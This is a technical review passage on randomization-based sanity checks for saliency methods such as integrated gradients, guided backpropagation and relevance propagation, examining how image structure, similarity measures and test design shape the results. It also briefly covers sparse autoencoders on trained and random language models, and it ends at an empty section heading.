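If two unrelated attribution maps are both zero at the black pixels, the expected rank correlation between their absolute values is 0.86 when half the pixels are black and 0.98 when 80% are. Sundararajan and Taly found a correlation above 0.8 between random vectors the size of an MNIST image with half the entries at zero. So the correlation of nearly 1 in the workshop paper could have come from two networks with nothing in common.

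The other choice was to take the absolute values of the attributions. Sundararajan and Taly repeated the cascading randomization on 50 MNIST images, and the result changed completely depending on which pixels they counted and whether they kept the attributions' signs.

| IG maps of the trained network and the randomized network | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Unsigned scores, all pixels | nearly 1 |
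| Unsigned scores, non-black pixels only | about 0.4 |
| Signed scores, all pixels | 0 |

Randomizing the output layer alone lowered the unsigned correlation for the non-black pixels to about 0.4, and randomizing more layers left it near that value.

### Why the correlation stops at 0.4

Randomizing the weights changes only one of the two factors in an integrated gradients score, the average gradient. With a black baseline, the other factor is the pixel's brightness, so a randomized network's attribution map is roughly the image multiplied by random numbers.

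For example, a linear model's gradient map is the list of its weights, so if the weights are random, the map is white noise. Its IG map multiplies each weight by the pixel's value, which gives a noisy copy of the image.

Suppose one pixel has a brightness of 1 and another 0.1, and their slopes are independent random numbers between −1 and 1. Ignoring signs, the bright pixel gets the higher score 95% of the time, because the dim pixel's score can't exceed 0.1. The same is true if we draw new slopes, so two maps that share only the image rank the pixels in the same order about 90% of the time.

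If we keep the signs, bright pixels lose this advantage. A bright pixel is as likely to get a large negative score as a large positive one, so it ranks above a dimmer pixel half the time in each map, and two maps agree on the order of the pair only half the time. The signed correlation can therefore fall to zero, while the unsigned one can't.

Sundararajan and Taly measured how much correlation the image alone produces by multiplying each image by two different random vectors and correlating the results. On the non-black pixels, the average unsigned correlation was 0.424 (99% confidence interval 0.413 to 0.437), which is about where the correlation between the trained and randomized networks' maps had settled. So the unsigned maps of the two networks seem to have almost nothing in common beyond the image itself.

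Including the image factor is reasonable because, if a linear model gives two pixels the same weight, the brighter one contributes more to the change in output from a black baseline. But a reader who sees a bright object in an unsigned map can't tell how much of that brightness comes from the network's gradients and how much from the photograph.

### What a viewer can see

Signed IG scores depend on the model's weights. Adebayo and colleagues found this on Inception v3 as well as on the small networks, so the claim that IG gives the same scores for a trained and a random network is wrong. The signs are also part of what IG computes. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in the model's output. Scores of 5 and −4 add up to a change of 1, but their absolute values add up to 9.

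However, the usual picture hides most of this dependence. It shows absolute values, so a pixel looks the same when it turns from strong support for a class to strong opposition. It also stretches the scores to fill the full brightness range, so a map whose scores sum to almost zero can look as bright as one for a confident prediction. Sundararajan and Taly found that the sum of the IG scores did approach zero as they randomized the network, because the network's score for the original class fell.

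Sundararajan and Taly suggested showing positive and negative scores in separate channels. In their pictures, parts of a handwritten 8 flipped from positive to negative as the randomization went on, and the highlights, which had followed whole strokes, broke into pieces. Showing the signs is better than discarding them, but it helps only viewers who know what to look for. The black background still has a score of zero, so the outline of the digit remains. Adebayo and colleagues also used signed colours and still found the shape of the input clearly visible. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that people look at the picture rather than the numbers, and that careless visualization can lose the information in the scores.

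The black pixels matter much less for photographs, where few pixels equal the baseline exactly, but multiplying by the image still matters. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in the full version of their paper, which they wrote partly to address the reply. They multiplied ImageNet photographs by pairs of random vectors and found that the photograph dominated the product, even when the vectors differed drastically. They concluded that when gradients look like noise, a method that approximates gradient times input might mostly return the input.

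### More recent measurements

*Playing the network backward* (2026) repeated the cascading test on 565 photographs with three standard classifiers, the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The table gives the unsigned rank correlation between each trained network's maps and those of its fully randomized version.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
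|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.013 | 0.148 | −0.003 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.233 | 0.010 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.207 | 0.277 | 0.272 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.020 | not tested |

IG kept more of its original ranking than the gradient map on all three networks, as one would expect if the image factor were responsible. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 were not quite fully randomized, because their normalization layers and a few other parts kept their trained values. VGG-16 has no such layers, so retained training can't explain its 0.207.

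The gap is larger on the HOG measure, where IG scores between 0.35 and 0.42 and the gradient map never exceeds 0.14. LIME, which scores whole segments of an image by hiding them in various combinations, reaches about 0.86 on VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, although its rank correlation is no higher than 0.26. LIME takes its segments from the photograph, so their borders appear in every map whether or not the network has learned anything.

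How sensitive IG looks to randomization depends heavily on the measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared maps for 28 images before and after randomizing a vision transformer. The rank correlation for IG was 0.086, which suggests the maps were almost unrelated. But the top tenth of the regions overlapped by 22.5%, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The paper describes IG as the most clearly sensitive of its six methods on all four measures. That seems inconsistent with IG's overlap, which was the second highest of the six, since higher overlap means lower sensitivity. The overlap is probably the more relevant measure for someone who looks only at the brightest spots on a map.

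### Taking the image out

If the image factor causes the resemblance, removing it should reduce the resemblance. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed IG on an Inception network with and without the factor (input − baseline). Without it, SSIM was almost half as high, and the maps looked random from the third step of the cascade onward. The signed rank correlation was near zero for both versions. In the label test on MNIST, the digit was still visible in the maps with the factor but barely visible in those without it.

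However, the shortened version measures how sensitive the output is to each input, not how much each input contributes to it. In the earlier example of 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ at (1, 10), the scores change from 3 and 5 to the slopes, 3 and 0.5. Leaving out the multiplication by the image makes it easier to see that the map depends on the weights, but the scores no longer add up to the output. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend computing both versions and comparing them, which takes almost no extra computation because the full version already requires the average slopes.

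Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, still multiplied the gradient by the input, but they did so for every class and compared the scores at each pixel. A pixel keeps its positive score for the chosen class only if no other class gives it a higher one, and it keeps a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. All other pixels are set to zero. In a randomized network, no class has an advantage, so with a thousand classes the chosen one keeps very few pixels. On VGG-19, the map went almost blank when they randomized any single layer.

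This fixes the map, but it can also hide features that contributed to the chosen label's score. A dog's fur may count in favour of several breeds, and if it scores slightly higher for another breed, it disappears from the map even though it raised the score of the breed the network chose. Gupta and Arora regard such shared pixels as less relevant to the chosen label. That is reasonable when asking why the network chose one breed over another, but less so when asking what produced the score.

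The problem largely goes away with text. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers. IG scores each number, and users add up the scores to get one per word. Kokhlikyan and colleagues did this for a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and randomized its layers from the top down. The explanations changed right away, with or without the equivalent of the image factor, and their median similarity to the original fell to about zero. They attribute this to positive and negative contributions cancelling in the sum, and to a word's list of numbers having no visible shape, like that of a bird or a digit, to carry over into the explanation.

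## Why do some methods reproduce the input whatever the model has learned?

With a black baseline, IG multiplies gradients by the image, which copies part of the image into the map. Guided backpropagation never multiplies by the image, yet its maps look even more like the input. The image must therefore enter its maps in some other way, which can be seen in a few very small networks.

### A linear model and a single filter

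For the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, the gradient map is the list of weights, and so is the SmoothGrad map, since averaging identical slopes changes nothing. With a baseline x′, IG gives

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × wᵢ

Adebayo and colleagues print this formula with an extra factor of ½, which comes from a stray α inside the integral. The factor is wrong because it violates completeness. For 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ at (1, 10) with a zero baseline, the scores would add up to 4 instead of 8. The error doesn't change the rankings, because it halves every score.

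Their other example is a convolutional network with one layer. It slides a 3 × 3 grid of weights, called a filter, over the image and computes a weighted sum zᵢⱼ at each position. It then applies a ReLU to each sum and adds up the results:

f(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU(zᵢⱼ)

A pixel away from the border enters nine of these sums, each time with a different weight. Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if the ReLU at position (i, j) is active and 0 if it isn't. By the chain rule, the slope at a pixel is

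∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ × wₖₗ

where k and l run from −1 to 1. The image affects this slope only by determining which of the nine ReLUs are active. In a uniform area, every sum equals the brightness times the total of the weights, so the ReLUs are either all active or all inactive, and every pixel gets the same slope. Near an edge the pattern of active ReLUs can change, and then the slope changes too.

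A single row of pixels is enough to show this. The table uses a row that steps from dark to bright and two filters with three weights each. It assumes that the row continues beyond both ends.

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Weighted sum, filter (2, −3, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | −3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Slope, filter (2, −3, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
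| Slope, filter (−2, 3, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The filters are opposites and neither was trained, yet the same three pixels at the edge stand out in both maps. This doesn't happen with every filter. With (1, 2, 1), all the ReLUs stay active, so the slope is 4 everywhere and the map doesn't show the edge.

Adebayo and colleagues suggested that a similar principle might hold for stacked layers. But the gradient map of a deep random network looks like noise, so the edges must get lost as layers are added. In the one-layer network, every ReLU receives the same positive signal from the sum above it. In a deeper network, the signals from above have both signs, and guided backpropagation treats the negative ones differently than the gradient does.

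### How guided backpropagation recovers the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what this difference does in a random network. Their network has a convolutional layer with many random filters, followed by ReLUs and a layer of random weights that produces the class scores. Take one small patch of the image, written as a vector y. Filter wᵢ is active there if wᵢ · y > 0, and a weight Vᵢ connects its output at that patch to the class score. The backward pass returns

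Σᵢ Vᵢ × wᵢ, summed over the active filters

For the gradient, Vᵢ is negative as often as it is positive, so the terms largely cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the terms with a negative Vᵢ. What remains is a sum, with positive weights, of random filters that all point to the same side as y. For every filter that leans away from y in one direction, there is on average another that leans equally far in the opposite direction. The sideways parts cancel, and the sum points along y. If all the weights come from a bell curve with standard deviation c, the average term is

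(c² / 2π) × y / ‖y‖

where ‖y‖ is the length of y. Putting the patches back in place gives the image, and it gives the same image for every class.

The recovery is exact only if all the patches have the same length, which Nie and colleagues assume in the last step of their proof but which isn't true of real photographs. For example, a uniform 3 × 3 patch with brightness 0.9 and one with brightness 0.1 both turn into a patch of ⅓s. The map should therefore keep local detail better than differences in brightness between flat areas, which makes it look even more like the output of an edge detector.

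The argument also holds only if there are many more filters than numbers in a patch. A 3 × 3 colour patch has 27 numbers, and it takes on the order of 1,000 filters to bring the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, the "patch" is the whole image. Nie and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units and a photograph of a cat, and got noise. Even with 70,000 units and a smaller photograph, the picture was worse than the one from a convolutional network with 64 filters. The crisp pictures therefore depend on the small filters as well as on the backward rule.

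The same analysis explains why the deconvolutional network fails completely without max-pooling, as Springenberg and colleagues had noticed earlier. The method discards negative signals on the way back but doesn't check whether the ReLU was active on the way forward. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, and signals return only to that value's position. The largest value usually comes from an active ReLU, so max-pooling mostly keeps signals from passing back through inactive ones.

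Guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image from a trained network. The network's first filters respond mostly to edges, so flat patches activate few of them and drop out of the map. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 from the bottom up, leaving the layers above random. Each further stage of trained convolutional layers removed more of the background, but loading trained weights into the fully connected layers at the top made almost no difference. Guided backpropagation therefore depends on some of what the network has learned, but barely on the part that chooses the class. The original report said that randomizing the early layers changes nothing, but Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced that result to a bug in the code.

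Nie and colleagues also compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 photographs. The gradient maps differed much more between classes than the guided backpropagation maps did, in both random and trained networks. Their explanation for the trained case is weaker than this evidence. They picked two units in the first fully connected layer, found that their weights had nearly the same histogram, and inferred that all units in that layer have nearly the same map. But two units can have identical histograms and have their large weights in different places.

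### Why later layers stop mattering

Guided backpropagation is one of several methods that replace the gradient with a different backward rule. Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation use the z⁺ rule, which redistributes each unit's relevance according to positive contributions only. If unit i has activation hᵢ and feeds unit j through the weight wᵢⱼ, it receives this share of j's relevance:

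[hᵢwᵢⱼ]⁺ / Σₖ [hₖwₖⱼ]⁺

where [ ]⁺ turns negative numbers into 0. Two other methods, deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation, use the same rule. The shares for one layer form a matrix Z without negative entries, and the map for a network with n layers is

Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ × v

where Z₁ belongs to the layer nearest the input and v holds the score of the chosen class. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a product of such matrices approaches rank one as it gets longer. A rank-one matrix turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. Once the product for the early layers is close to rank one, the later layers can change little except the overall scale or sign of the map, and the usual rescaling for display removes the scale.

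Suppose every layer has two units and the matrix with rows (¾, ¼) and (¼, ¾). If all the relevance starts on the first unit, the split is 0.75 to 0.25 after one layer, about 0.56 to 0.44 after three, and 0.5005 to 0.4995 after ten. If it starts on the second unit, the splits are the same with the units swapped. After ten layers, it is almost impossible to tell where the relevance started. Each layer mixes its inputs in positive proportions, so the possible results always lie between the columns of the matrix, and this range narrows with every layer.

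Negative entries can prevent this. The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) rotates every vector by 45 degrees, so two vectors at right angles stay at right angles through any number of layers.

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect in real networks by replacing the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors and propagating both down to the input. If the resulting directions agree, the map can't contain much information from the layers above. They used 200 images and tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified rules. Under the z⁺ rule, its median was within one millionth of 1 even on the small network. Maps for the correct class and a random one were also almost identical, with a structural similarity very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for methods that don't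 converge.

The gradient avoids this problem because its matrices keep their negative entries. Methods built on the true gradient, including SmoothGrad, gradient times input and IG, avoid it too, as does the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, which keeps both signs. In networks made of ReLUs, max-pooling and linear layers without biases, that rule is the same as gradient times input. Grad-CAM and methods that only vary the input, such as LIME and SHAP, don't use a modified backward rule.

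DeepLIFT was the only modified rule in the experiments that did not converge. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too. Having some negative entries doesn't always prevent convergence. A popular variant of relevance propagation doubles the positive contributions and subtracts the negative ones, and it still converged.

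Practitioners often combine rules, using the basic one for the fully connected layers and a converging one for the convolutional layers. With this combination, randomizing VGG-16's weights changed the map, but mainly by making whole regions brighter or darker. The fine detail stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the combination didn't solve the problem.

The theorem about matrices doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which isn't a matrix product because it clips the signal itself. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer one explanation for both failures in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They show that guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule both filter out terms that point away from a layer's activations. This aligns the signal with the activations at one layer, which helps align it with those at the next layer down, until the map aligns with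 the image. Their version of Nie and colleagues' result requires only that the random weights favour no direction, not that they come from a normal distribution.

They also dispute the claim that the top layers don't matter. Randomizing those layers left the maps much the same, but deleting most of their weights, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs in one linear layer, removed much of the content. This shows that "independent of later layers" is too strong. It is less of a problem for the theorem, which excludes matrices with empty columns. Sixt and colleagues had also already found that convergence in convolutional layers can be local, so the top layers can still dim whole regions.

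Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps represent the information a network uses for its decision, rather than scores for the pixels. That seems too strong, because a map that is nearly the same for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" may show which parts of the photograph activate the network, but not which parts it treated as evidence for the cat.

The gradient avoids this problem but is still not reliable. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, trained networks on images with a handwritten digit placed at random in the top or bottom half and an uninformative pattern in the other half. The networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction, but the gradient maps highlighted both halves. When the digit was always at the top, the maps highlighted only the digit. The gradient reflected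 what the network had learned, but it didn't show what the network used in a particular image because it also highlighted places that mattered only in other images.

### A shift that the model cancels

An attribution can also change when nothing relevant in the model has changed. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, took a network f₁ that classifies handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then added a constant m to every input and built a second network, f₂, that compensates for it. A unit in the first layer of f₁ computes w · x + b, so the matching unit in f₂ gets the bias b − w · m:

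w · (x + m) + (b − w · m) = w · x + b

The layers above the first receive the same numbers as before. The two networks have the same weights, outputs and slopes for each digit, and differ only in how their inputs encode it. Kindermans and colleagues argue that an attribution should therefore stay the same, a requirement they call input invariance. Implementation invariance doesn't cover this case, because f₁ and f₂ are different functions that take different inputs.

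With m = −1, so that pixel values run from −1 to 0, the gradient map and guided backpropagation's map didn't change. This is only weak evidence for guided backpropagation, because its map depends on the weights and on which ReLUs are active, and the shift affects neither. Gradient times input failed. If a pixel has a slope of 3, its score falls from 3 to 0 when the pixel is white, and from 0 to −3 when it is black. The scores move from the digit to the background, although both networks treat the digit in the same way.

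IG's scores depend on the baseline. An all-zero baseline is a black image for f₁ but a white one for f₂, so the scores change in the same way. If the baseline is instead the lowest pixel value in the data, it is black for both networks, and IG gives them identical scores.

Kindermans and colleagues then showed that this version also fails when the shift differs from pixel to pixel. They added a checkerboard to every image and adjusted the biases to cancel it, and the checkerboard appeared in the IG maps with either baseline. They could also make gradient times input produce a chosen picture s for a particular digit x. To find the required shift, they divided s by the slopes pixel by pixel and subtracted x. When s was a hand-drawn cat and the shift was limited to 0.3 to keep the digit visible, the cat appeared in the maps for gradient times input and for IG with both baselines.

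For IG, the fault lies in the choice of baseline, not in the formula. If the baseline and the input both shift by m, the whole line between them shifts by m too. The gradients along the line and the change in each feature stay the same, so the scores stay the same whatever m is. After the checkerboard shift, the checkerboard itself is f₂'s equivalent of a black image. A uniform baseline then represents a different picture than it did before the shift, and IG correctly measures the difference from that picture.

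A user who receives a model without its preprocessing code could easily make this mistake. Many image pipelines subtract the average colour, so an input of all zeros represents a plain image of that colour rather than a black one. The user can avoid the mistake by choosing an unprocessed image as the baseline and preprocessing it the same way as the input. This is not possible with gradient times input, because its reference point is always zero.

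## What does passing or failing a randomization test show?

A randomization test destroys a model's behaviour and checks whether the attribution scores change. How much they should change is much less clear than in the test by Kindermans and colleagues, where the model's behaviour was unchanged and the scores were expected to stay the same. Most later criticism of randomization tests concerns cases where a faithful map would stay fairly similar.

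### When both maps should look alike

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld argue that similar maps for a trained and a random network are no evidence against an attribution method when the images are handwritten digits on a black background. The trained network presumably uses the digit, so a faithful map highlights it. The random network also responds mainly to the digit, because there is little else to respond to, so a faithful map may highlight it too. Yona and Greenfeld suspect the same problem with ImageNet, where most photographs show one centred object.

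They call the task a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher tests it on. They therefore average the difference between the two maps over several tasks t that the same image x could belong to:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) × Pr(t | x)

Here S is the map, Mₜ is the network trained on task t, and M′ is the random network. The researcher sets the weights directly, which rules out confounding, so "confounder" isn't quite the right word. The underlying complaint, that Adebayo and colleagues tried too few kinds of task, is fair.

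Yona and Greenfeld built three tasks where the maps for trained and random networks should differ. For the first, they cut off the bottom half of about half the digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones. On a whole digit, guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for this network and a random one. For the second, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each image. They trained one network to identify what, if anything, had been added and another to identify the digit, both to 99% accuracy. Each network's map highlighted the object that network had learned to classify.

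The third task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the group of five classes that included espresso, never from the other group. A fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy, and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network and for the pretrained network before fine-tuning.

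So guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned. This fits Nie and colleagues' finding that the method depends on the early layers, which can help with these tasks by suppressing the irrelevant object. But the evidence is only a few pictures, and Shah and colleagues found that even plain gradient maps highlighted the uninformative half of the image in a fairly similar task. The result also gives little reassurance to a radiologist whose own network produces nearly the same map with random weights.

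### What a random top layer leaves in place

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the usual cascade randomizes layers from the top down, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for much of the test. If the network is g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g is the random upper part, the output can't depend on a pixel that φ ignores, whatever g is.

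For example, suppose φ outputs only x₁ + x₂. A faithful method must then give x₃ a score of zero for every network built on φ, trained or random. These shared zeros make the maps more similar.

Binder and colleagues kept the trained weights of VGG-16 up to layer 12 and randomized all the weights above it. Layer-wise relevance propagation still highlighted faces, the outline of a fish, and the ball and flagstick on a golf course. It still marked the surface of a lake and the grass as irrelevant.

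Binder and colleagues also proved that large activations tend to keep their influence when the next weights are random. Suppose one activation is five times as large as another, and the larger one raises the value of the next unit. If the weights come from a bell curve centred on zero, the smaller activation raises that value by more in only about 6% of draws. But a hundred small activations together outweigh the larger one in about 35% of draws. The theorem covers one unit, and for whole networks they rely mainly on example images.

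Finally, they consider skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When they randomized one late convolutional layer of ResNet-34, the network's scores for the thousand classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. If randomization changes a network's behavior only slightly, the explanation should also change little.

This objection is good against randomizing one layer at a time but weaker against a cascade, which begins with the layer that computes the class scores. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 fell to chance at the first step. The argument about ignored pixels also no longer applies at the end of the cascade, when no trained layers remain.

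It therefore matters where in the cascade a map stops resembling the original. *FedXCrop* (2026) ran the test on a network that detects crop diseases, using 40 photographs of apple leaves. The table gives the rank correlation with the original map.

| Randomized so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| and the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| and the four blocks below it | 0.29 | 0.32 |
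| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, because low-level image structure determines much of its map regardless of what the classifier has learned. This seems only half right, because image structure would still be there after full randomization, yet the correlation dropped sharply once the four blocks below became random. Most of the correlation that remained after the first two steps must have come from trained weights in those blocks, as Binder and colleagues would predict.

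### Noise gets the best score

The way researchers compare maps causes a separate problem. SSIM, the most common measure for photographs, multiplies a term for average brightness by this term for patterns:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small window, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. With variances of 1 and C = 0.01, a covariance of 0.5 gives a value of about 0.5, while a covariance of 0 gives about 0.005. Binder and colleagues proved that, if the covariance can't be negative, a map with zero covariance minimizes the expected size of SSIM. Independent noise has zero covariance with everything, so a method that ignored the model and returned random numbers would get a nearly perfect score.

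Running such a method twice on the same network would easily catch it. The gradient map would come out the same both times, because its apparent noise is fixed by the weights and the input. So the gradient passes the randomization test fairly. But its very low similarity reflects both its dependence on the weights and its noisiness, and SSIM can't separate the two. A smoother map that depended on the weights just as much would have a higher similarity, and so would seem to do worse on the test.

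Other measures have the opposite bias. In the vision-transformer test in *qZACH-ViT*, one method based on attention weights had a cosine similarity of 1.000 between its maps before and after randomization, which suggests that nothing changed, but a rank correlation of −0.130. This can happen when the scores in a map are almost equal. For example, the scores (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, although they rank the two features in opposite orders.

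### Opposite winners in an occlusion test

Binder and colleagues became suspicious of randomization tests because another test gave nearly opposite results. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each with patches from a blurred copy, and measured how far the network's prediction for the class fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than the gradient map, gradient times input and IG, although guided backpropagation had done worse than all three under randomization.

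*Playing the network backward* reports the same gap for a vision transformer. After full randomization, the gradient map's rank correlation with the original map was about zero. The version of relevance propagation that doubles positive contributions and subtracts negative ones kept a correlation of 0.454, the highest of all the methods. But relevance propagation did better than the gradient in a removal test, scoring 6.97 against 8.08 (lower is better).

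That paper also compared the backward calculations. It described each one as a distribution over paths from the output to the input, and measured the distance between the distributions for the trained and the randomized network. Randomizing a single layer moved the distributions far apart, even where the maps stayed similar. The method's calculation therefore depends on the weights, but much of that dependence disappears when the method adds the paths up into one score per pixel. This is still a failure, because the user gets only the map.

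I doubt we can safely conclude that the occlusion result clears guided backpropagation, because both test results can be right.

If a photograph shows one object, the strongest edges are usually in the same region as the evidence for the class, so an edge map can do well without reflecting how the network chose the class. Blurring also destroys the detail that guided backpropagation highlights. The comparison didn't include an edge detector, which would have shown how well a method can do without using the network.

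In *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022) found the reverse pattern with brain scans. They trained networks on three data sets, with 44 to 58 people in each, to identify, for example, which body part a person was moving or what kind of picture the person was looking at. For the occlusion test, they set the highest-scoring points of each scan to zero and recorded how many they had to remove before accuracy fell to chance.

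IG, relevance propagation and gradient times input needed fewer removals than the gradient map, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. But guided backpropagation was among the methods whose maps changed most in both the weight and label randomization tests. It therefore did well on randomization and poorly on removal, the reverse of what Binder and colleagues had found.

The size of the networks may explain the first difference. According to Nie and colleagues, guided backpropagation needs on the order of 1,000 filters to reproduce a patch of 27 numbers accurately. The brain-scan networks had 8 or 16 filters per layer, for patches of at least 27 numbers, so there was little reason to expect a copy of the input. The replacement values may explain some of the second difference. Gradient times input measures contributions relative to zero, and Thomas and colleagues used zero as one of two baselines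 for IG, so setting points to zero suits both methods better than blurring does. A method's result on either test evidently doesn't hold for a different network and kind of data.

### Two attempted repairs

Hedström and colleagues proposed two new versions of the weight test, which they call the Model Parameter Randomisation Test, or MPRT. Smooth MPRT reduces the advantage of noisy methods by averaging each map over N noisy copies of the input before comparing:

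similarity = ρ((1/N) Σₖ e(x + gₖ), (1/N) Σₖ ê(x + gₖ))

e is the map for the trained network, ê is the map for the randomized one, gₖ is random noise, and ρ is SSIM. With 50 copies, the similarity rose considerably for the gradient methods and barely changed for guided backpropagation. But the largest gap between methods only shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging removes most of the noise, then noise explains only about a tenth of the gap.

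Averaging also changes the method under test. Averaging the gradient over noisy inputs produces SmoothGrad, so when Smooth MPRT is applied to the gradient, it in effect scores SmoothGrad instead. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that noisiness is arguably a property of a method, and that removing the noise before testing could give unrepresentative results.

Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into 100 bins, calculates the share pᵢ in each bin, and measures how much the entropy ξ rises when the whole network becomes random:

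ξ(e) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

score = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

If 90% of the scores fall in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomization makes the split even, the entropy rises to 0.69 and the result is 1.13. The reasoning is that a random network's predictions are more disordered than a trained one's, so a faithful explanation should become more disordered too.

Random attributions, which Hedström and colleagues included as a control, ranked lower than under the original test. Guided backpropagation moved above the gradient methods. But in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or one version of relevance propagation ranked below random numbers, which counts against the measure at least as much as against the methods. Entropy also ignores position. If randomization moved every high attribution from a dog to the grass behind it, the bins would hold the same numbers as before and the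 test score would be 0, although the explanation had changed completely.

Hedström and colleagues compared the tests by checking whether each one gave stable results after slight changes to the inputs or weights and different results after severe changes. Efficient MPRT was the most reliable in nine of 16 combinations of data, network and attribution methods, and Smooth MPRT in the other seven. The average scores were 0.65 for Efficient MPRT, 0.62 for Smooth MPRT and 0.61 for the original MPRT, where 1 is perfect. These improvements are small, and many of the individual differences are within the margin of error.

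They also randomized the weights from the bottom layer up. The maps then changed faster, including those of guided backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected in the usual order. The maps from every method they tested changed to some extent, so they concluded that all the methods pass if the only requirement is that the weights have some effect.

Some researchers already use these versions. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates explanations for aerial and satellite images, combines Efficient MPRT with a comparison of the maps for two different classes. The class comparison leaves the trained network unchanged, so it doesn't require deciding what a faithful map of a random network should look like.

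### Text and language models

Kokhlikyan and colleagues concluded that explanations are more sensitive to randomization for text than for images, but they based this mainly on SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they used the signed rank correlation for both, the typical value fell to about zero for each. The difference may therefore come as much from the measures as from the data.

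Short texts also make the test less precise. If two rankings of n features are unrelated, their rank correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). This is about 0.004 for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels but 0.45 for a six-word review, so a correlation of 0.4 on one short review could easily arise by chance. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that the correlations varied more for text.

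In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a language model's activations as a long list of units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each unit represents a recognisable concept. They often check this by having a language model describe what activates a unit, then testing whether the description identifies the right words in other texts.

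Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For the largest model, descriptions of the autoencoders' features worked about equally well for the trained and random versions. The descriptions performed close to chance only for a control that gave each word a new random code every time it appeared.

The units themselves differed, though. In the random models, units at every depth mostly responded to one word or a few. In the trained models, units in later layers were less tied to particular words. A random network still passes on information about its input words, so "responds to the word *river*" may be a correct description of one of its units. As with the digit on a black background, an explanation can be correct for both networks without showing what training added.

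The result of a randomization test also depends on the choice of measure. *SAEBench* (2025) compared autoencoders for trained and random versions of a Pythia model with a billion parameters. The autoencoders for the trained model did only slightly better on automated descriptions, but significantly better on most measures that use labelled concepts. Failing the test on descriptions alone would therefore have been a poor reason to reject them.

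Full randomization is only one possible comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomizing a single block, randomly rotating a layer's activations, or using a partly trained copy of the model. A partly trained copy could show whether a finding appears only after the model has learned the relevant skill. Passing such tests is still a low bar, according to the paper.

### Using the result

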